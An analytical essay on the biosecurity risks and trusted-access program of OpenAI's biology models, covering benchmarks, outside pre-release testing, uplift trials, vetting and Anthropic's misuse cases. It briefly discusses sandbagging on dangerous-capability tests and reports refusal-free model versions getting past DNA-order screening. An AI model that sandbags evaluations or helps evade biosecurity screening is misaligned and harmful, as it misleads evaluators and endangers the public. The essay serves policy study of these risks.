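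These calculations are crude. Both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the real uncertainty smaller. But TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each procedure, and a model that misunderstands a procedure may get all three wrong, which makes the uncertainty larger. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also gained 7.4 points on Labwork Bench, which measures a similar skill, and this is some separate evidence of improvement. The model probably improved at troubleshooting experiments, but it is unclear by how much.

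GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power to answer, outscored GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on knowledge of dangerous biology. It scored 55.34 percent on virology troubleshooting and was slightly ahead on biorisk knowledge. OpenAI had expected this, because it hadn't specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or the creation of biological threats. The specialized model's added risk probably comes more from refusing fewer requests than from any extra knowledge.

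### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the Critical threshold

For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting but replaced the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four new ones:

- AAV capsid packaging prediction concerns a virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. A capsid is a virus's protein shell, which has to pack the genetic material inside it.
- SHP2 protein function prediction concerns a human enzyme that helps control cell growth. Mutations in it can contribute to cancer.
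- The coronavirus-ACE2 cell-entry screen concerns the human protein that the Covid-19 virus uses to get into cells.
- Phage-plasmid co-evolution concerns viruses that infect bacteria and the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry.

These subjects are closer to what a protein or virus does than simple binding is. The coronavirus test has the most obvious connection to pandemics. A model that could predict which animal coronaviruses can enter human cells would help health agencies decide which ones to watch, but it might also interest an attacker.

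The change also makes sense because the old protein test was so hard. A test on which every model scores close to zero can confirm that models are bad at a task, but it gives little warning that they are slowly improving.

GPT-Rosalind-6 very likely belongs at High or above. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology in June, including the cheapest, and gave GPT-6.2 the same rating in November, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A biology model released between them would probably not rate lower. Critical seems unlikely, since GPT-6.2 came out 18 days after GPT-Rosalind-6 and didn't reach that level, but extra training in biology could make a difference.

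By November, OpenAI was also separating the evidence for the two levels. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists one set of tests for High and another for Critical, whereas in June the company had put all six tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in a single list.

Two other exercises, both with GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models, are relevant to the definition of Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of both. In one, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and tried to get it to suggest new biological threats. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. This is some evidence that the model does not reach Critical, but two experts can try only a limited number of approaches, and OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons.

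In the other exercise, Sequitur Research asked the model to run a project in a simulated laboratory. Without further guidance, the model had to plan several weeks of work on three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The exercise relates to the part of the definition about working without people. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying, so it can't use the exercise to set a firm threshold.

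Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident. He notes that its scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on those for Critical. He also worries about "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a reason to trust a low score somewhat less, though it doesn't prove that the model sandbagged on biology.

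### SecureBio's outside assessments

SecureBio, the nonprofit building the wastewater early-warning system, tested several of OpenAI's general models before release. Its reports on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra do not assess GPT-Rosalind. The GPT-5.5 report is the most relevant, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from that model.

SecureBio isn't completely independent of OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation funds its detection work and OpenAI decides who gets early access to the models. But SecureBio says it kept control of its methods, and it published findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI.

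SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The later of the two versions it received scored 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. No human expert who had taken the test had scored higher. The score is close to the 53.7 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 on its own set of SecureBio questions, which makes OpenAI's figure more credible.

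The model got 56.2 percent on a molecular biology test and 64.7 percent on one about human pathogens of particular concern. It got 53.2 percent on 96 questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio reports margins of 0.2 to 0.6 points, but these appear to reflect how much scores varied when the model answered the same questions repeatedly. By the same calculation as before, a different set of 322 virology questions could easily move the virology score by 3 points.

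Three biologists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking to the model. When one of them gave it some samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments much like those in an unpublished study. But it also misread a scientific paper and repeated the false claim until the biologist pointed out the mistake, which a novice might never have noticed.

SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5 would probably help experienced people more than novices, because it tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses less, so the difference may be smaller with that model.

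GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in late June, did better still. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it has the highest score of any model tested up to then on three of the four knowledge tests. It got 68 percent on the test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. (That implies a score of about 59 percent for GPT-5.5, higher than in April, so the version or the settings must have differed.)

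SecureBio also gave GPT-5.6 Sol longer tasks. The model rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the rebuilt tools achieved 82 percent of the original performance on average. A version of the model without refusals also found a way past one commercial program for screening DNA orders. The method was already known, and SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The version representing OpenAI's planned release refused the screening task. SecureBio's experts concluded that the model meaningfully helped even experts with dual-use work, but still needed a person's judgment.

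The latest of these assessments is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The human expert baseline is 21.6 percent. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. It improved modestly on the human pathogen test but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. In versions without refusals, it scored 69.8 percent on getting past DNA screening, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 percent. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed and found no sudden jump in biological ability.

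The knowledge scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. SecureBio also found that an early version, tested with its filters off, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI corrected this before the release.

Between April and November, OpenAI's best general model gained about nine points on SecureBio's virology test. Over the same period, the only published comparison of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its parent model showed no gain in virology from specialized training. If OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-6 on a GPT-6 model, it is probably considerably better at virology than the June version, whether or not OpenAI trained it specifically in virology.

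### From right answers to laboratory work

OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do with the model's help, but the tests measure what the model can do on its own. Even SecureBio's comparisons with human experts test the model working alone.

Laboratory work takes more than a correct answer, because someone also has to keep cells alive, avoid contaminating them and notice when a sample looks wrong. A novice may not know which detail to mention to the model, or may understand its advice and still do the step badly. In November, while discussing its tests of ordinary laboratory skills, OpenAI said that real experiments fail, produce ambiguous images and give conflicting results, and that benchmarks built from the pictures chosen for scientific papers may not capture these problems.

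An attacker also needs equipment, a place to work and biological material. Most people who could get help from a model don't want to hurt anyone. The tests don't measure how many do, or how long those people would keep trying after a few months of failed experiments. OpenAI's vetting is supposed to deal with intent, but no benchmark measures how well it does so.

These omissions generally make the models look more dangerous than they are, but others make them look less dangerous. Most benchmark questions end after one answer, while a real user can return the next day with a photograph of the failed experiment and ask again. The user can also combine several models with specialist software, and can ignore the 40 percent of answers that are wrong if mistakes are easy to recover from.

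Two trials comparing people with and without AI help give rather different impressions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which the research nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks imitated the work of producing a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group.

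That is four people against five, so the trial couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect on finishing the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

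The effect was much clearer when participants worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI and other institutions found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on some tests. Together, the trials suggest that AI closes the gap in knowledge much faster than the gap in practical skill, at least for beginners. But the laboratory trial used models released most of a year before GPT-5.5, and newer ones may be better at guiding someone through a failed experiment.

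Neither trial fits GPT-Rosalind very well, because few novices can get it. OpenAI gives it to organizations whose trained biologists already have laboratories, so the more likely threat is a skilled employee with bad intentions. A trial for that risk would have to recruit experienced scientists and give them harmless but unfamiliar laboratory work. Some would use GPT-Rosalind and others a general model with its usual refusals. The trial would also show how much GPT-Rosalind helps honest scientists.

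## The case for giving defenders special access, and the case against

OpenAI argues that the world is safer if biodefense teams get GPT-Rosalind early, even though the model could also help an attacker. The argument rests on three premises:

1. AI's abilities in biology will keep spreading, whatever OpenAI does with its own model.
2. Defenders can turn those abilities into protection.
3. Vetting keeps most attackers away from GPT-Rosalind.

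If all three are true, OpenAI concludes, early access for defenders lowers the overall risk.

The idea that carefully steering technology can make the world more secure predates the program. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) and Buterin (2023) for this view. The post adds that little research had examined how to make language models help biosecurity without increasing the danger. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange calls defensive acceleration perhaps the most important strategy against extreme AI risks. Moulange also complains that no one seems to have got beyond the slogans; OpenAI has at least named some projects.

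### How fast the abilities spread

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, describes how a researcher asked several models about a technique for removing human DNA from a patient's sample, which makes it easier to find the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered in under four minutes for five cents. An expert molecular biologist scored that answer 85 percent and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75 percent.

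This was one harmless question with one judge, so it can't show how much open models would help with a weapon. But it supports OpenAI's first premise as it applies to ordinary expertise. It also shows why defenders complain about general models, since the technique is useful for detecting pathogens.

Companies also copy each other's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns to train rival models on Claude's answers, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the copied exchanges concern biology. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but its explanation of how abilities spread is plausible.

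Governments may be able to slow this down. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a study by the research organization RAND that proposes nine measures, some of which would restrict biological data and tools as well as general AI models. The study's lead author, Steph Guerra, is more worried about openly available tools and data than about those that drug companies keep to themselves. She wants tiered access that would give legitimate scientists the datasets that are easiest to misuse. She also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests there is still time to act.

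So OpenAI's first premise is too strong if it means that nobody can affect the pace. But OpenAI can reply that its argument still holds at a slower pace, because defenders would have more time to prepare before attackers catch up.

Fast progress in open models is a bigger problem for the argument. If they match GPT-Rosalind within a year, defenders have only that long to build something that will still be useful afterwards. They could probably finish a DNA screening tool in that time, but not a vaccine factory.

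### What defenders need besides a model

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders. Better models can quickly improve laboratory advice and biological design, but the physical infrastructure for defense takes much longer to expand. If they are right, giving the same model to both sides would favor attackers.

Attackers face physical limits too. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the nonprofit SecureBio, contrasts biology with hacking, where a model can act directly on digital systems. Defenders can do their laboratory work openly, with large budgets and many colleagues. But they have the bigger job, since an attacker may need only one working pathogen while defenders have to protect whole populations.

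The Harvard policy report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how big that job is. It proposes deterring biological attacks by making them less likely to succeed, and calls for the United States to prevent more attacks, detect outbreaks earlier, trace their origin and respond faster.

The authors have some ties to OpenAI's partners. One author, named Shankar Sundaram, also advised the project and wrote about a national data foundry. He is almost certainly the Livermore director whom OpenAI quoted in May. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Shivshankar Sundaram* lists his previous job as senior director for biodefense on President Biden's National Security Council. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the Harvard project, was Biden's homeland security adviser at the time, according to the Belfer Center's *New Report — Deterrence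 by Resilience*.

Another contributing author, Beth Cameron, sits on Livermore's Bioresilience Advisory Group and works on a contract with CEPI, according to a biography from the National Academies. So at least two authors have links to organizations that OpenAI named as partners. These links are a reason for some caution about their call for more funding for programs led by CEPI and others. They matter less for the advice on law and hospitals, because OpenAI's partners have little to gain from it.

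The table compares what a model could plausibly contribute with what the Belfer Center, the Harvard institute that published the report, recommends.

| Task | What a model could do | What else the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Assess what an unfamiliar sequence does | A law requiring suppliers to check orders and customers |
| Detecting outbreaks | Sort through genetic data for unusual signals | Wastewater sampling, laboratories and several years of guaranteed money |
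| Tracing an outbreak's origin | Look for signs that someone engineered the pathogen | A reference library of such signs, and agencies that share data |
| Testing treatments | Help draft a trial plan and analyze the results | Hospitals with trial staff and contracts ready before a crisis |
| Making treatments | Suggest ways to improve production | Factories that the government can call on in an emergency |

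A model could help with every row of the table, but mostly with reading, designing and analyzing. For example, if CEPI's five Ebola vaccine candidates were waiting for trials, a sixth from GPT-Rosalind would have had to wait too.

A model may be able to help soonest with DNA screening. The Belfer Center recommends that suppliers screen sequences by function, as Fourth Eon hopes to do, so its advice fits OpenAI's program well. But the center also warns that U.S. rules don't bind every private supplier, which limits what a better tool can achieve.

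*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related case for controlling physical bottlenecks such as DNA synthesis and specialized equipment. These controls should keep working even if a dangerous model becomes public, as long as an attacker still needs the materials. A government with limited money for biosecurity might reasonably pay for such controls before AI tools. OpenAI's program doesn't force that choice, because OpenAI itself pays for the model use and some participants are working on DNA screening.

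So the second premise is partly true. Better models can speed up some defensive work, but much of the protection depends on budgets and laws that OpenAI doesn't control. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's benefits for biosecurity as to its threats, which is fair. A good part of that attention should go to putting the models' answers into practice.

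### Five cases from Anthropic

OpenAI's third premise is about who gets access. Anthropic's September report is the best public evidence on how hard it is to judge a biologist's purpose. It describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

| Case | The research | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant proposal to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original request |
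| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study planning and data analysis | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| 4 | A catalog of venom molecules and software to optimize them | Helped build them | Mostly allowed it |
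| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic doesn't offer its service in the countries where these scientists worked. Some used American servers to hide their location, and others went through resellers. In the first case, a platform served dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and later routed biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

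Anthropic claims that the scientists used its models in ways that could support weapons development, but it doesn't assert that any of them meant harm. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, called the situation "incredibly nuanced". Some headlines suggest more than the report establishes. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes the cases as Claude "being used to develop biological weapons".

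Several of the projects had obvious peaceful uses. Knowing which mutations help bird flu infect mammals could help health agencies spot a dangerous natural strain. The venom project was a search for painkillers and antidepressants, though some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. In the fifth case, the scientist told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The scientist could have been hiding a weapons program, or trying to keep a rival from stealing an unpublished idea.

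Anthropic describes Claude's help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical and does not claim that Claude made an attack imminent. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the media repeats the company's unverifiable claims without question. The complaint is fair, but there is a good reason for the secrecy. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic withheld the names partly because it wasn't sure what the scientists were trying to do. Publishing them could have ruined or endangered someone who was making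 a vaccine.

Despite these doubts, the cases intensified the debate over whether to slow AI progress, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026).

### What the cases mean for vetting

Anthropic supports OpenAI's case by concluding that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Its automated filters block requests related to known biological weapons, but they can't distinguish a painkiller researcher from a poisoner when both ask the same technical question. This reasoning holds up, even though Anthropic runs such programs and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

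Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose three levels of customer checks, modeled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) adds that controlling who gets a tool also makes it easier to oversee how people use it.

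OpenAI's checks would probably have stopped some of the people in Anthropic's cases. A reseller with a randomly generated email address should have trouble passing a business review and an identity check. An organization that has to put its own name on the application also has something to lose.

But checking credentials alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic says the bird flu researcher had a "credible institutional context". Four of the five projects had some connection to a state or military institution. These scientists might have done well on a form that asked about their qualifications, their laboratory and the public benefit of their work.

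A scientist can also be honestly mistaken about the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, and would have sincerely told a reviewer so. To find out the real purpose, the reviewer would have had to look at who was paying for the work, who else would get the results, and what related laboratories were doing.

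A company with accurate facts about an institution still has to interpret them. Anthropic treated a plan to do the chikungunya work at a military institute as a warning sign, while OpenAI treats a national security mission as a point in favor of its government partners. Both judgments may be right, but they depend on which governments the company trusts, so vetting can't be a neutral test of scientific merit.

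The service in the first case also didn't retain users' questions and answers, which hid what they were doing. Anthropic now argues that safe access needs some data retention as well as checks on the user and the institution. This is awkward for OpenAI, which has promised its government partners strong data protection.

Finally, an attacker may not need approval. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a model, and used one for about three weeks. An attacker who stole a key from a developer in Rosalind Biodefense could use GPT-Rosalind under that developer's name until someone noticed.

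Vetting probably keeps out most casual attackers and many fraudulent ones. It gives much weaker protection against a skilled scientist at a respectable laboratory, the sort of person who could get the most out of GPT-Rosalind.

### How Anthropic and Google grant access

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was only for trusted-access customers and had safeguards designed to support cybersecurity and life-sciences work.

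Anthropic has been trying to block fewer biology requests in the public version of its model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5, an earlier version, by about 85 percent. Anthropic still blocked sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology. So a cancer researcher might have managed with the public model, while someone developing an antiviral drug would have had more reason to seek special access.

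OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind extra training in biology and looser limits. The training may make the model better at specialized work, but users can have to wait while OpenAI adapts its latest general model. Under Anthropic's approach, trusted users can get the newest general model right away.

Google has also restricted access to some of its science tools. In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, but gave the trained model only to academics who applied, and only for noncommercial use. In February 2025, Google offered its AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, to selected organizations through a "Trusted Tester Program". These weren't biodefense programs, and the limits on AlphaFold 3 probably also protected Google's drug-discovery business.

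### Whether early access lowers the risk

Even if all three premises are true, OpenAI's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Early access lowers the overall risk only if

B > n × m × d

Here B is the expected harm that defenders prevent because they have the model, n is the number of people with access, m is the share who misuse it, and d is the extra expected harm from each misuser.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people have access to GPT-Rosalind and one in 5,000 would misuse it. Even though 99.98 percent of users would be honest, whether the program was a good idea would depend on what the two who weren't could do with GPT-Rosalind that they couldn't do with a public model, and on what the other 9,998 achieved.

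Both B and d depend on how much GPT-Rosalind differs from the alternatives. If open models are nearly as good, neither misusers nor defenders gain much from special access. OpenAI therefore can't cite the spread of AI to dismiss the danger of its program while claiming the full benefit for defenders. The potential benefit and danger are both greatest while GPT-Rosalind is clearly more capable than other models or refuses much less.

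Someone who misuses the model gets the information immediately, while a defender may need years to turn an idea into an approved vaccine. Software for DNA screening or outbreak analysis could help defenders much sooner, which is a good reason for OpenAI to favor such projects.

The third premise also leaves out accidents. Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases are already a serious weakness while AI is expanding what researchers can do. A well-meaning team could pass every check on its motives and then accidentally infect a technician. OpenAI's best answer is that it excludes dangerous gain-of-function research and asks organizations about their governance. That should help, but its published rules don't mention inspecting laboratories, and it isn't clear that OpenAI would be good at inspecting them.

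### Who decides who is a defender

OpenAI chooses which organizations get GPT-Rosalind, and some critics think a private company shouldn't have that power. A news article from the model's launch, reposted on Currier's ethics blog, raised the question of whether companies should make such weighty decisions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in it that he thought developers were restricting their best models because they were genuinely worried. OpenAI replied that trusted access lets it offer stronger systems sooner to verified users while managing the risk.

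The best defense of OpenAI choosing who gets access is that somebody has to, and the United States has no public body that licenses people to use biology models. If OpenAI didn't choose, it would have to release the model to everyone or to nobody.

But this justifies OpenAI's role only until a government sets rules. Banks decide which customers to accept, but governments write the rules against money laundering and inspectors check whether banks follow them. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI writes the rules, applies them and judges how well they work. The Belfer paper describes this kind of voluntary restraint as useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure. It calls for a federal body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set standards for testing and risk assessment. Rosalind Biodefense may suffer less from that pressure than the commercial product, because OpenAI earns nothing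 directly when it approves a free user.

A government would have its own biases and might favor its own laboratories and allies. It could also be slow. Still, a rejected applicant could challenge a published standard more easily than a private judgment given without detailed feedback.

### Scientists outside the United States

OpenAI originally limited access to American customers, as Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI starts offering a biology tuned AI LLM model* (2026) noted at the launch. This raised the problem of unequal access abroad. Dangerous outbreaks often begin in countries with far less money for research, and a local team may see the first cases weeks before anyone in Washington does.

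OpenAI has a fairly good answer, because it never limited the biodefense program to Americans. A public health institute in Kinshasa could seek free access, even though the government pathway is for the United States and its allies. Outsiders can't see how such applicants fare with American reviewers, who may know less about them.

The problem is harder in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Some of them may have excellent virologists, and a few may have weapons programs. Excluding everyone there loses some useful work on diseases that cross borders, but admitting people one by one would require Anthropic to work out what a foreign government is doing in secret.

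### Reporting to the public

Outsiders also have to judge the program without approval figures or any account of misuse, although OpenAI promised to share general findings. In OpenAI's defense, the program was only six months old in early December. Because it had few participants, even a short description of an incident might identify one of them. A detailed account of how OpenAI caught someone could also help others avoid detection.

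These are reasons to leave out details, but they don't justify publishing nothing. Anthropic's September report has many gaps, yet it shows that a company can describe suspected misuse, admit that its filters let some of it through, and still protect the people involved. The Belfer proposal would go further and make incident reporting compulsory for high-risk AI systems. OpenAI could start by publishing yearly counts of applications, approvals and revoked accounts, which would be of little use to an attacker.
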